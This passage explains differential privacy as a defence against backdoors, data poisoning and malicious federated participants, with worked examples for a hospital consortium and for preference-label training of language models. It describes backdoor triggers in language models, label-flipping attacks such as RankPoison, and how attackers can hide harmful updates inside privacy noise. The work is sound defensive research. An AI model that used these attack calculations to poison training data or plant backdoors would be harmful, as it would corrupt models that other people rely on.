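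Group privacy limits the effect of poisoned training records, but a backdoor attacker also alters the input when the model is used. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (May 2026) covers both changes with one guarantee. The developer trains many models with DP-SGD on the same data, with fresh randomness each time. Each model classifies the test image with fresh Gaussian noise added, and the most common label becomes the prediction. A certificate proves that the prediction would stay the same if an attacker added or removed up to R training records and also shifted the test image by up to a given distance.

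The proof treats the whole procedure, from training data and test image to predicted label, as one private algorithm. Let p₁ be the winner's share of the vote and p₂ the runner-up's, and suppose the procedure satisfies (ε, δ) for the entire attack, meaning all R records and the shifted image together. The definition of differential privacy then implies that, after the attack,

the winner's share is at least 1 − e^ε · (1 − p₁) − δ

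the runner-up's share is at most e^ε · p₂ + δ

With p₁ = 0.9, p₂ = 0.05, ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, the winner keeps at least 72% and the runner-up gets at most 15%, so the label is certified. At ε = 2, these bounds become 25% and 38%, so the proof fails.

Every private algorithm satisfies a whole curve of (ε, δ) pairs, so using only one pair discards information. The paper computes the curve for each DP-SGD step and for the noise on the image, combines the curves numerically, and uses the best point for each share. It also corrects an earlier DP-SGD certificate by Liu and colleagues, which did not account for the fact that changing R records can shift the gradient sum R times as far as changing one.

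The experiments fine-tune a pretrained image classifier on two standard sets of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles). They measure certified accuracy, the share of test images that the vote labels correctly with a certificate for a given attack. The paper plots certified accuracy against the size of the attack. It lists reduced ordinary accuracy as a limitation but gives no figure for it.

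Its settings do permit a rough calculation of how large an attack a certificate can cover. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. Each enters a batch with probability q = 0.00256, the noise level is σ = 3, and eight passes over the data take T = 3,125 steps. Over the whole run, the push from R poisoned images grows in proportion to T, while the noise partly cancels and grows only with √T. The largest possible ratio of push to noise is

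R · q · √T / σ ≈ 0.048 · R

According to the paper, DP-SGD at these settings behaves much like a single addition of Gaussian noise, so this ratio determines the outcome. A 90% to 10% vote holds as long as the ratio is below 1.28, which allows 26 poisoned images, about 0.05% of the training set. A 99% to 1% vote allows 48 poisoned images. If the attacker can also shift the test image by one standard deviation of the noise added to it, the squares of the two ratios add up, and the limit for the 90% to 10% vote falls from 26 to 16.

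These settings give a strong privacy guarantee of about ε = 0.15 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Applying the group privacy formula to that single (ε, δ) pair would certify only ten poisoned images for the 90% vote. Using the whole curve more than doubles that number.

The vote also weakens the privacy guarantee, because every model is trained on the same records. If the vote needs 1,000 models, ε rises from about 0.15 for one model to about 7 for all of them together. A developer who wants both protections has to state the ε for the whole vote.

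Deep partition aggregation, which the paper also analyses, shows even more clearly that a method can give a useful robustness certificate without useful privacy. The developer splits the data into N parts, trains one model on each and combines their predictions by vote. Changing R records affects at most R models, so with 100 parts, ten poisoned records can change at most ten votes. In differential privacy terms, one record corresponds to δ = 1/N = 0.01, which is acceptable for certifying the vote but far too large to protect patients' privacy.

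The certificates would be hard to extend to the hospitals' language model because the consortium would have to fine-tune it many times, and the Gaussian noise added to images has no direct equivalent for typed questions. The guarantee also covers only the records used in fine-tuning, so it would not cover a backdoor already present in the starting model.

### Measured resistance in language models

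Models trained with DP-SGD can resist poisoning better than the formal bounds suggest. *Amulet* tested this on the language model Llama-3.2-3B, training a small set of added parameters to classify the sentiment of sentences. An inserted word or phrase triggered the planted backdoor. At ε = 1, DP-SGD suppressed the backdoor when only a few training records were poisoned. Accuracy fell by up to 7.6 percentage points, compared with up to 2.0 points at ε = 8. Earlier studies of DP-SGD against backdoors had produced mixed results.

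The group privacy bound is too weak to explain this success. At ε = 1, it allows three poisoned records to multiply the probability of the attacker's label by 20. A sentiment classifier has only two labels, so even a clean model will sometimes give the attacker's label by mistake, and 20 times that probability can exceed 100%. More likely, real attacks fall short of the worst case the bound assumes, in which every poisoned gradient has the full clipping length and points in the same direction throughout training. Real gradients change direction, and they shrink as the model learns the poisoned examples, so the effect of a few records may never exceed the noise. This resistance gives no assurance against an attacker who designs records to keep their gradients large, or who plants more of them.

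Poisoning can also attack privacy. *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026) describes an attack that makes a small language model leak a chosen secret from its training data. DP-SGD stopped the attack only at noise levels that made the model useless. The paper's explanation is that DP-SGD limits each record's influence on the parameters but not on the shape of the loss around them. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the post-processing property, because anyone who has the parameters can compute that shape, and poisoned records don't void the guarantee. The attack may instead have worked because the usable noise levels correspond to a large ε, or because the secret appears in more records than the unit of privacy covers. In either case, the formal guarantee for the secret was already weak. Without poisoning, the same extraction method failed at every noise level tested, so a developer who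 tests for leaks only on a cleanly trained model could miss this weakness.

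## Differential privacy and malicious participants when the server is not trusted

Suppose the forty hospitals don't trust the server, so each one adds privacy noise to its update before sending it. Privacy and resistance to bad data, which support each other when the server is trusted, now conflict, because a robust aggregation rule has to limit malicious updates while the noise scatters the honest ones.

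A calculation for one training step shows how large the effect can be. Each hospital computes the average gradient of 100 notes, with clipping length C and σ = 1. The noise has standard deviation 0.01C in each of the one million parameters, so its total length is about 10C. Suppose the true gradient is the same at every honest hospital and has length C, the maximum after clipping. Noise then puts any two honest updates about 14C apart. If the four malicious hospitals each send a vector of length 9C pointing directly against the gradient, those vectors are also about 14C from every honest update, so the server cannot identify them by distance. In the plain average of all forty updates, the attack contributes 0.9C against the gradient and the honest hospitals contribute 0.9C along it, so the two cancel and the model learns nothing from this step.

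Without noise, the honest updates would be identical and the malicious ones would stand out at a distance of 10C. The noise also hampers the attackers less than it hampers the server. The noise in honest updates points in a new random direction at every step and partly cancels over a training run, while the attackers can push against the gradient at every step.

### The 2021 conjecture

Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD*, concluded that this conflict makes the combination impractical for large models. Their robustness criterion requires the aggregation rule's expected output to point roughly along the true gradient at every step. The only known way to verify this was a sufficient condition on the honest updates:

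(typical distance of an honest update from its mean) / (length of the true gradient) ≤ k

where k depends on the aggregation rule, the number of participants n and the number of malicious ones f. Privacy noise increases the distance in proportion to √d, where d is the number of parameters. A larger batch reduces it, because one record then moves the average less and needs less noise to hide it. To satisfy the condition, either the batch has to grow with √d or the share of malicious participants has to shrink as the model grows.

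For the image model ResNet-50, which has 25.6 million parameters, Guerraoui and colleagues put the required batch at more than 5,000 records per participant. To apply the same formula to the hospitals, suppose the server uses minimum-diameter averaging, which picks the n − f updates that are closest together, measured by the distance between the two farthest apart, and averages them. Its k is (n − f)/(√8 · f), or about 3.2. With δ = 10⁻⁵ and a budget close to ε = 1 for each step, every hospital needs a batch of at least 3,000 of its 5,000 notes. At ε = 0.1 per step, it needs 30,000 notes, more than it has.

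Guerraoui and colleagues also trained a small classifier of phishing websites, with 69 parameters. In the attacks, five of the eleven participants were malicious. Batches of 50 were enough for training to succeed under either the attack or the noise alone. With both, training needed batches of 500 to reach the same accuracy. The researchers described this as a conflict that is hard to resolve in practice, not as a strict impossibility.

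In their follow-up paper, *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD*, Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues (2021) proved that no aggregation rule satisfies the condition once participants add any noise. As training approaches a minimum of the loss, the true gradient shrinks to zero but the noise does not, so the ratio eventually exceeds any k. Some combinations of local noise and robust aggregation still worked in their experiments, even when they violated a relaxed version of the condition.

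Those experiments consisted of 2,295 training runs on small images, with 15 participants and a network of about 80,000 parameters. With three malicious participants and ε = 0.2 per step, larger batches restored much of the accuracy. Training generally needed batches of at least 1,000 to match the accuracy that private training without attackers reached with batches of about 50. In the hardest setting, with six malicious participants and ε = 0.05 per step, accuracy on Fashion-MNIST (images of clothing) stayed well below 60% even with batches of 1,500. The same network reaches about 84% without noise or attacks.

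The criterion is too restrictive because it tests each step separately. Training can succeed even if many individual steps go wrong, as long as the errors average out. In a note added later to the follow-up paper, the researchers describe the criterion as restrictive and cite a 2023 analysis with a more general one.

### A lower bound on the combined cost

That analysis is by Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*. They measured the training error, which is how far the model's loss on the honest participants' data remains above the lowest achievable loss. They proved that no algorithm that is both locally private and robust can guarantee an error below the order of

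d/(ε²nm²) + f/(nε²m²) + fG²/n

Here n is the number of participants, m the number of records each one holds, f the largest number of malicious participants and d the number of parameters. The budget ε applies to the privacy of one record at one participant. G measures how much the honest participants' data differ. The average squared distance between an honest participant's gradient and the mean of all honest participants' gradients is at most G². The formula leaves out constants and logarithms, so it gives only orders of magnitude.

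The term d/(ε²nm²) is the error due to privacy alone. It grows with d because every parameter receives noise, and it falls as participants or records increase. The term fG²/n is the error due to robustness alone. If honest hospitals treat different kinds of patients, a malicious hospital can pass itself off as an honest one with unusual patients, and collecting more notes or adding less noise will not expose it.

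The interaction term f/(nε²m²) appears only when the system has to be both private and robust. To derive it, Allouah and colleagues consider one participant with a private dataset, f others who hold only the value −1, and the rest, who hold only +1. The algorithm can't identify the malicious participants, so its answer has to be accurate for every group of n − f participants, including groups that contain the private dataset. Such an algorithm also reveals a fairly accurate average of that dataset. Differential privacy limits how accurate this average can be, which limits the algorithm's accuracy.

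For the hospitals, with n = 40, m = 5,000, f = 4 and d = 1,000,000, the formula gives the following at ε = 1:

| Source of error | Term | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy alone | d/(ε²nm²) | 0.001 |
| Interaction | f/(nε²m²) | 0.000000004 |
| Robustness alone | fG²/n | 0.1 · G² |

The error from the interaction is f/d of the error from privacy, or four parts in a million. Differences between hospitals matter far more, adding more error than privacy does once G² exceeds 0.01.

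The full formula is proven as a lower bound only for a narrow range of ε. In the proof of the privacy term, all n participants hold copies of the same dataset. This uses the privacy guarantee n times, so the proof requires a budget of ε ≤ 1/(4√(2n · ln(m + 1))), which is about 0.0096 for the hospitals. At that budget the privacy term is about 11, on a scale where ignoring the data gives an error of at most 1. The full lower bound therefore applies to the hospitals only at budgets too small for them to learn anything useful. A separate proof of the interaction term covers any ε below 1.

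The matching upper bound is more useful for choosing a system, and it holds for ε up to ln(1/δ), or 11.5 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Allouah and colleagues built an algorithm called Safe-DSHB, whose error matches the formula up to constant and logarithmic factors. Each participant clips its gradients, averages them, adds noise and sends the server a running average of its noisy gradients over many steps. This running average, called momentum, smooths out some of the noise before the server looks for malicious updates. The match requires a bowl-shaped loss with a single minimum, which neural networks don't have. For other smooth losses, Allouah and colleagues proved only an upper bound.

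The proofs also assume that gradients have a known maximum length. Islamov, Malinovsky and colleagues (2026) removed that assumption in *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions*, using two layers of momentum and a different form of clipping. Their guarantee covers losses with many minima, but they tested the method only on MNIST. They also point out that the published error rate of one earlier method contradicts the lower bound, because the proof of that rate assumes that the participants' running averages are independent and identically distributed.

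The conflict between privacy and robustness remains when there is no server. *On the Tradeoff between Privacy Preservation and Byzantine-Robustness in Decentralized Learning* (Ye, Zhu and Ling, 2023) studies participants who exchange models directly with their neighbours. Each participant applies a robust rule to the models it receives, and the rule's error can be as large as a fixed multiple of the largest distance between an honest neighbour's model and the average of the honest models. Privacy noise increases that distance, and therefore the damage malicious neighbours can do.

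### Aggregation rules for noisy updates

The interaction is small only if the server uses a suitable aggregation rule. With a coordinate-wise median, which takes the median of each parameter separately, the interaction term in the upper bound has an extra factor of d. For the hospitals, this raises it from four millionths of the privacy term to about four times that term.

The extra factor arises because attackers can shift every parameter at once. Suppose the four malicious hospitals send a very low value for one parameter. The median of all forty values then falls between the 16th and 17th of the 36 honest values, about 0.14 standard deviations below the honest median. This shift is harmless in one parameter, but if the attackers do the same in all one million, choosing the harmful direction for each, the shifts add up to a vector of length 0.14 × 10C = 1.4C, while the true gradient has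 length at most C.

SMEA, or smallest maximum eigenvalue averaging, looks at whole vectors instead. Allouah and colleagues designed it for Safe-DSHB. It works as follows:

1. List every possible group of n − f updates.
2. For each group, find the direction in which its updates vary most, and record the variance in that direction.
3. Choose the group for which this variance is smallest, and output its average.

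Privacy noise spreads over many directions, whereas a coordinated attack concentrates in one. In the example at the start of this section, the noise of the 36 honest hospitals has a variance of about 2.8C² in the direction where it varies most. Replacing four of them with the four attackers raises the largest variance to about 10C², so SMEA selects the honest group. To avoid exclusion, the attackers have to reduce their distance from the honest average from 10C to about 5C, which roughly halves the harm they can do.

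SMEA is (f, κ)-robust with κ = 4f/(n − f) · (1 + f/(n − 2f))², or about 0.56 for the hospitals. Its weakness is that the server has to check every group at every training step. There are 91,390 groups for forty hospitals with four malicious ones, and about 17 trillion for 100 participants with ten malicious ones.

A cheaper rule, called CAF (covariance bound-agnostic filter), appears in Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants*. Instead of comparing groups, it gradually reduces the weight of suspicious updates:

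1. Give every update a weight of 1.
2. Compute the weighted average and the direction in which the updates vary most around it.
3. If the variance in that direction is the smallest so far, remember this average.
4. Reduce each update's weight in proportion to its squared deviation along that direction. The update that deviates most drops to zero.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the total weight falls below n − 2f, then output the remembered average.

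In the earlier example with one number per participant, nine honest participants send values between 0.8 and 1.2 and the attacker sends −19, so the average is −1. The attacker's value differs from the average by 18 and the honest values by about 2, so CAF reduces the attacker's weight to zero and the honest weights to about 0.99. In the next round the average is 1.0 and the variance is tiny, so CAF stores 1.0. The next reduction brings the total weight below the limit, and CAF outputs 1.0.

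Each round eliminates at least one update, so CAF needs at most about 2f rounds, or eight for the hospitals. Its guarantee is slightly weaker, with κ about 0.84 instead of 0.56. In an experiment on MNIST, five of the 15 participants were malicious and trained on wrong labels. CAF reached about 90% accuracy, almost the same as training without attackers, while the best of three standard rules, including the coordinate-wise median, barely exceeded 50%. The experiment used the noise level for a trusted server, so the conditions were milder than they would be under local privacy.

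### Why more noise can first hurt and then help

The formula by Allouah and colleagues concerns training error, but a hospital needs a model that works on new patients. The model's loss on new data exceeds the lowest achievable training loss by the sum of two errors. Optimisation error is the gap between the model's loss on the training data and the lowest achievable training loss. Generalisation error is the gap between its loss on new data and its loss on the training data. For example, if the lowest achievable training loss is 0.30 and the model's loss is 0.40 on its training data and 0.45 on new data, the optimisation error is 0.10 and the generalisation error is 0.05.

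Adding noise for privacy usually reduces generalisation error, because a model that depends little on any one record can't fit the quirks of its training set. Boudou and colleagues proved that when some participants are malicious, the noise reduces this error only if it is large, and smaller amounts increase it.

Their proof uses an attack with two phases. The malicious participants know every honest record except one, which is the most that differential privacy assumes an attacker can know. At first they behave inconspicuously and collect the honest participants' noisy updates. Then they use those updates for membership inference on the unknown record, and push the model in a harmful direction only if they conclude that the record was in the training data. The final model therefore depends heavily on whether one record was present, and this kind of dependence makes a model generalise badly.

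Noise gives the attackers more room to hide a harmful push, as in the calculation at the start of this section, so each correct guess does more damage. But it also makes correct guesses rarer. Suppose the attackers accept a 5% false alarm rate. They detect the record 26% of the time if it shifts what they observe by one standard deviation of the noise, but only about 6% of the time, barely above the false alarm rate, if the shift is a tenth of a standard deviation.

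While membership inference still works, the growing damage from malicious participants outweighs the benefit of privacy, and generalisation error rises in proportion to the noise. Once membership inference fails, the benefit is larger, because differential privacy keeps the generalisation error below (e^ε − 1 + δ) times the largest possible loss. At ε = 0.1 this is about 10.5% of the largest loss, and it goes to zero as ε does. The change occurs when ε is of the order of √ln(1/δ), which is 3.4 at δ = 10⁻⁵, but the proof doesn't determine the constant. Without malicious participants, the harmful effect disappears from the bound.

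A model can have low generalisation error and still perform poorly. If the noise overwhelms the data, a yes-or-no classifier ends up guessing, with a loss of about 0.69 on both training data and new data. Its generalisation error is zero, but its optimisation error in the example above has grown from 0.10 to 0.39. Boudou and colleagues show that strong privacy stops malicious participants from worsening generalisation, but optimisation error still increases.

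Boudou and colleagues tested the prediction with seven participants, usually including one malicious one, and gave each honest participant 200 records. They used few participants because SMEA requires a lot of computation. The rise and fall appeared clearly for simple classifiers on synthetic data and on MNIST. A neural network trained on CIFAR-10 behaved similarly, though those results are harder to interpret and the theory doesn't cover such networks. They note that practical privacy budgets usually fall in the range where more noise makes generalisation worse. A hospital that strengthens privacy within that range should expect both kinds of error to grow.

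### Noise that cancels between participants

The hospitals can avoid part of this problem if they trust one another a little, even though they don't trust the server. CafCor, the system for which Allouah and colleagues designed CAF, requires each pair of participants to agree on a secret random seed before training. At every step, both members of the pair use the seed to generate the same random vector, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Each participant also adds some private noise. The server receives very noisy updates, but the shared vectors cancel when it adds the updates together.

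Suppose every shared vector and every private one has variance 1 in each parameter. Each hospital shares one vector with each of 39 others and adds a private one, so its update carries noise of variance 40. In the average of the 36 honest updates, the vectors that honest hospitals share with one another cancel. Each honest hospital still contributes its private vector and the four it shares with malicious hospitals, so the average has a noise variance of 5/36, or 0.14. If each hospital had instead added independent noise of variance 40, the average would have a noise variance of 40/36, or 1.1.

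The cancellation is exact only if both members of a pair get the same weight. If hospital A adds a vector v and hospital B subtracts it, and the filter gives them weights of 1 and 0.7, then 0.3v remains. If the filter drops B, all of v remains. CAF has to reweight updates to resist attacks, so some noise always remains.

Malicious participants can also collude with the server by revealing their seeds. The server can then subtract the four vectors that each honest hospital shares with them. It still can't read any single update, because the vectors that honest hospitals share with one another remain secret. But when it adds up all 36 honest updates, those vectors cancel out, and only the private noise protects the sum. CafCor therefore needs private noise if every malicious participant might collude. The private noise is unnecessary if at least one of them keeps its seeds secret, because the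 vectors it shares with the honest hospitals then protect the sum.

According to CafCor's privacy formula, the hospitals' noise protects each of them as well as independent noise of variance 34 would if nobody colludes, or of variance 18.5 if all four malicious hospitals collude. Independent noise of variance 18.5 would leave a variance of 18.5/36 = 0.51 in the honest hospitals' average, so CafCor reduces the variance by a factor of 3.7 for the same protection.

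Allouah and colleagues compare the arrangements by how their error grows. Their privacy guarantee covers a whole participant, so the number of records m does not appear in the error rates.

| Arrangement | Error from privacy noise, ignoring constants | Relative size for the hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted server | d/(n²ε²) | 1 |
| CafCor, with all malicious participants colluding | (f + 1)d/(n²ε²) | 5 |
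| Independent local noise | d/(nε²) | 40 |

The constants matter for a group as small as the hospitals, and they leave CafCor with no guaranteed advantage over independent noise. The shared vectors still spread out the honest updates, and CAF's guarantee weakens as the spread grows. In the worst case the guarantee allows, an attacker could cause a squared error of about 0.96 per parameter, on top of the 0.14 that remains in the honest average, for a total of about 1.1. With independent noise that gives equal protection, the attacker could cause an error of 0.43 and the honest average would contain 0.51, for a total of about 0.94. CafCor would still help if real attacks fall well short of this worst case.

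CafCor helped in the published experiments. Allouah and colleagues trained a network of 431,080 parameters with 100 participants who had similar data. The malicious participants used an attack called A Little Is Enough, which shifts the honest average by a fraction of the honest updates' spread, so more noise allows a larger shift. With five malicious participants and no collusion, CafCor reached 83% accuracy on MNIST and 72% on Fashion-MNIST, matching ordinary private training with a trusted server and no attackers. Ordinary training with independent local noise reached roughly 30% at best.

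When all five malicious participants colluded with the server, accuracy fell by 8% on MNIST and hardly at all on Fashion-MNIST. With ten malicious participants, collusion reduced accuracy more, especially on MNIST, but CafCor still clearly outperformed independent noise.

The privacy budgets in these experiments were very large, between 26 and 28 on MNIST and 39.6 on Fashion-MNIST. At ε = 27.8, the guarantee allows one participant's data to raise the probability of an outcome by a factor of about a trillion, which is practically no protection. Protecting a participant's entire dataset is difficult, especially with only 100 participants. The experiments show that noise that cancels out recovers most of the accuracy lost with independent noise, but not that the hospitals could train a useful model with a privacy budget small enough to protect them.

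It is also unknown whether CafCor's error is the lowest possible under its assumptions. A similar question is open even in the standard setting. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026) gives an algorithm with the best possible error rate for protecting all of a participant's data when the server is trusted, but leaves the best rate for an untrusted server as an open problem.

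### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation is another way to avoid local noise. Participants encrypt their updates so that the server can compute the sum without reading any single update. They then need to add only enough noise to protect the sum, as a trusted server would. However, robust rules need the individual updates. A median has to sort them, and SMEA and CAF have to measure how they vary. Encryption schemes can add encrypted numbers efficiently, but Allouah and colleagues note that operations such as medians and nearest-neighbour searches require far more computation. CafCor avoids this problem because its server can read every update, although only in noisy form.

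Designers of encrypted systems therefore tend to limit the size of each update instead of comparing updates with each other. *Federated learning with differential privacy and an untrusted aggregator* (Liu and Gupta, 2023) describes Aero, a system for training on very large numbers of phones. Each phone encrypts its update and attaches a zero-knowledge proof that the update's length is within a limit, which reveals nothing else about the update to the server. Small, randomly chosen committees of phones generate the privacy noise and decrypt only the noisy total. Aero's accuracy is comparable to that of training without privacy. By contrast, the paper cites an image classifier that reached 62% accuracy with ordinary training but only 10% with local noise, which is chance level for its ten classes.

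Limiting the length of updates stops a participant from sending an enormous one, but not from sending a harmful one within the limit. If the limit is C, the four malicious hospitals can together push the sum by 4C. The 36 honest hospitals easily outweigh them if their updates all have length C and agree. Late in training, however, the honest updates may agree on a gradient of only 0.1C. They then add up to 3.6C, and the four attackers can reverse the direction of the step. Aero assumes that no more than a few percent of phones are malicious, whereas the consortium has to allow for 10% of its hospitals.

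## Private and corrupted labels in preference training

After training the model on clinical notes, the hospitals might ask doctors which of two answers to a question is better, and train the model on their choices. Like the distributed gradients, these choices need protection from snooping and tampering. Each choice is a single bit, so the conflict between the two protections is much easier to calculate than it was for gradients. Its size depends on whether an attacker tampers with the choices before or after the privacy noise is added.

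### How preference labels train a model

A preference record consists of a prompt, two candidate answers and a label stating which answer the annotator preferred. The usual assumption, called the Bradley-Terry model, is that each answer has an unknown reward r, and that

P(the annotator prefers answer 1) = s(r₁ − r₂), where s(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, an advantage of 1 gives 73%, and an advantage of 2 gives 88%.

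Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the labels in two stages. Developers first fit a reward model, which scores answers, so that its scores predict the labels. They then train the language model to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving far from the starting model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model. It treats β · log(π(y)/π₀(y)) as the reward of an answer y, where π(y) is the probability that the current model gives that answer, π₀(y) is the same probability for the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Training then minimises

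−log s(reward of the preferred answer − reward of the rejected answer)

Swapping the label reverses the direction in which a record pushes the model. Neither method checks whether the preferred answer is true.

The label can be the only sensitive part of a record. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) points out that the prompts and answers are often public or written by a model, while the choice between answers can reveal an annotator's beliefs. For example, a doctor's choice between answers about assisted dying could reveal their views on it. *Exposing Privacy Gaps* (2024) presents a membership inference attack on preference data.

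Labels are also easy to poison. An attacker can add new records or flip existing labels. According to *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026), the number of records an attacker has to add grows in proportion to the dataset's size. Every annotator has access to the labels and can flip them without writing new text. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes RankPoison, an attack in which a malicious annotator flips labels so that the trained model gives unusually long answers whenever a prompt starts with a trigger word.

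### Randomised response and its correction

In the survey about cheating in exams, randomised response flipped 25% of the answers. In the general form, the annotator's device flips a binary label with probability

q = 1/(1 + e^ε)

and otherwise keeps it. Keeping is exactly e^ε times as likely as flipping, so the reported label is locally private with budget ε and no δ.

Flipping pulls every average towards one half. If a share p of annotators prefers answer 1, the expected share of reported labels in its favour is

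p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = q + (1 − 2q)p

To recover p, the server subtracts q and divides by 1 − 2q. Dividing by 1 − 2q is the same as multiplying by the correction factor

c(ε) = 1/(1 − 2q) = (e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1)

Suppose 10,000 doctors compare the same two answers and 60% prefer the first. At ε = 1, about 54.6% of the labels the server receives favour the first answer. The server subtracts 26.9 percentage points and multiplies by 2.16 to recover the 60%. This correction also magnifies random error, which more labels would reduce. The standard deviation of the estimate is about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 0.5 without privacy.

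### Corruption before and after privatisation

Suppose an attacker changes 5% of the labels in favour of the first answer. If this happens after privatisation, the share of labels favouring that answer rises from 54.6% to 59.6% in the data the server receives. The correction multiplies the extra 5 percentage points by 2.16, so the estimate is 70.8% instead of 60%.

If the attacker acts before randomised response, the share of doctors who appear to prefer the answer rises from 60% to 65%. Randomised response shrinks the extra 5 points to 2.3, and the correction restores them to 5, so the estimate is 65%.

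| ε | Labels flipped for privacy | Correction factor | Bias if corruption comes first | Bias if corruption comes after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.9% | 2.16 | 5% | 10.8% |
| 0.5 | 37.8% | 4.08 | 5% | 20.4% |
| 0.1 | 47.5% | 20.0 | 5% | 100% |

This simplified derivation covers the expected error in a single average and assumes that all the attacker's changes push in the same direction. Unlike random error, the bias doesn't shrink as the dataset grows, as long as the attacker's share of the data stays the same.

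A better local method would not avoid the problem. *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy* (Cheu, Smith and Ullman, 2019) compares users who lie about their data but run the randomiser honestly with users who send arbitrary messages. If m of n users are malicious, lying shifts an average by about m/n, while sending false messages can shift it by about m/(εn). The paper proves that the larger shift is possible under every local method in which users' messages don't depend on replies from the server. Privacy makes each message almost independent of the data behind it, so the server's estimate has to be sensitive to small changes in the messages. If users choose among d options instead of two, false messages can distort the estimated frequencies by a further factor of about √d, which is a reason to have doctors compare answers in pairs.

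A label from an annotator who skips the randomiser therefore counts as corrupted after privatisation, even if nobody changes it later. If the four malicious hospitals supply 10% of the labels and control their own devices, they can shift an average by 21.6 points at ε = 1 and by 40.8 points at ε = 0.5.

### From an average to a language model

A language model has to learn from thousands of different comparisons. Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, showed that the order of privacy protection and corruption still matters for RLHF and DPO, under linear assumptions. They assume that a known function turns each prompt and answer into a list of d numbers, called features. For RLHF, they assume that the reward is a weighted sum of the features, with unknown weights. For DPO, they assume that the logarithm of the model's probability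 for an answer is also a weighted sum of the features, apart from a normalising constant, and that some choice of weights gives the best possible model.

Under either assumption, the difference in reward is a weighted sum of x, the difference between the two answers' features. The labels then follow

P(label = 1) = s(θ · x)

This is logistic regression, a standard statistical problem, with an unknown list of weights θ. Zhou and colleagues proved that the error in the estimated θ limits how far the trained model's average reward can fall below the best achievable.

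Fitting θ to private labels involves replacing each received label z, which is 0 or 1, with c(ε) · (z − q), whose average over the random flips equals the true label. At ε = 1, a received 1 becomes 1.58 and a received 0 becomes −0.58. An attacker who changes a 0 to a 1 after privatisation therefore raises this value by c(1), or 2.16.

Their attacker can inspect the whole dataset and then change a share α of the labels. The resulting error bound has two parts. The random error is proportional to c(ε) and shrinks with the square root of the number of labels. The error from corruption does not shrink, and grows as follows:

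| Data | Corruption first | Privatisation first |
|---|---|---|
| General case | √α | c(ε) · √α |
| Comparisons that vary enough in every feature direction | α | c(ε) · α |

The second row has the same form as the result for a single average. The general case is worse because an attacker can corrupt every comparison of a rare type. With α = 5%, √α is about 0.22. The table leaves out factors that depend on how well the data cover the possible answers. These factors favour a cautious form of RLHF over DPO, because it only needs comparisons covering what a good model would say, while DPO needs them to cover what any candidate model might say.

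Zhou and colleagues also tested the effect of the order of corruption and privatisation on GPT-2 large, a neural network that doesn't satisfy the linear assumptions. GPT-4o wrote 1,697 financial questions, each with a preferred low-risk answer and a high-risk one. They trained the model with the corrected loss and 10% corruption, and a larger model compared its answers with the starting model's. At ε = 1, the trained model won 69.6% of comparisons when corruption came first and 65.4% when privatisation came first. At ε = 0.5, it won 64.4% and 58.6%. The standard deviation over five runs was about 5 points at ε = 1, so that difference may be due to chance, but it was under 3 points at ε = 0.5, which makes the difference there more convincing. With no corruption, the model won 65.8% at ε = 0.5, so corruption before privatisation lowered the win rate by only 1.4 points.

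The attack in this experiment was much milder than the one in the proof, because it made randomly chosen labels wrong instead of picking the most damaging ones. The order of corruption and randomised response mattered because randomised response flips some wrong labels back to the right ones. At ε = 0.5, about 40% of the final labels are wrong if corruption comes first and 44% if it comes last.

### Results without the linear assumptions

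The later paper *SquareχPO* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) allows any set of candidate models that contains the best one. It does this by replacing the usual logarithmic loss with the squared difference between the predicted probability and the label. The logarithmic loss grows without limit when a model confidently contradicts a label, so one corrupted label can have a very large effect. The squared loss has a maximum, which limits that effect. The paper bounds the error from corruption by √α if labels are corrupted before they are privatised, and by √(c(ε) · α) if they are corrupted afterwards.

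Weng, He and Zhou (2025), in *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment*, reanalysed the same algorithm and improved the bounds to α and c(ε) · α, which match the growth for a single average. Known lower bounds for simpler problems grow at the same rate, so the extra harm from late corruption is real and not a weakness of the proof. They found the same gap in online training, where the model collects new labels on its own answers as it learns.

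These results assume a weaker attacker, who corrupts each label independently with probability α and can't choose the labels that would do the most damage. For general models, guarantees against the stronger attacker remain an open problem. The bounds also include a factor of at least e^(2R), where R is the largest possible reward. At R = 5 this is about 22,000, so the bounds show how the error grows but can't certify a particular model. Weng and colleagues' experiments tested privacy without corruption. On a public dataset of safety preferences at ε = 0.5, models trained with three different corrected losses won between 61.5% and 62.0% of comparisons, so the choice of loss seems to matter little when nobody tampers with the labels.

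### Where to privatise the labels

If the hospitals trust the server, they should send it the raw labels and let it add the randomness. Dishonest annotators and hospitals can then corrupt labels only before the server adds it, so their influence stays at α.

Jiang and colleagues designed PrivDPO for this arrangement. Flipping a label changes only one number in a record's DPO gradient, a multiplier that sets the size and direction of the update. PrivDPO randomises this multiplier and adds no noise to the individual parameters. The team trained Qwen2.5-3B on a dataset of dialogues. With PrivDPO at ε = 1, the model ranked two test answers as the annotators had for 63.6% of pairs, compared with 64.8% without privacy. Randomised response without the correction reached 60.3%. DP-SGD, which also protects the text, reached only 55% at ε = 16.

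Randomised response would have done better with the correction. In a single pass through the data, its updates would then have exactly the same distribution as PrivDPO's. At ε = 1, both add 0.58 to the multiplier with probability 73% and subtract 1.58 with probability 27%. Giving PrivDPO the raw labels therefore does not improve accuracy over corrected local labels, and the advantage of the trusted server is its resistance to tampering. For several passes, the server should randomise each label once and reuse the result, because PrivDPO uses another ε of the privacy budget on every pass.

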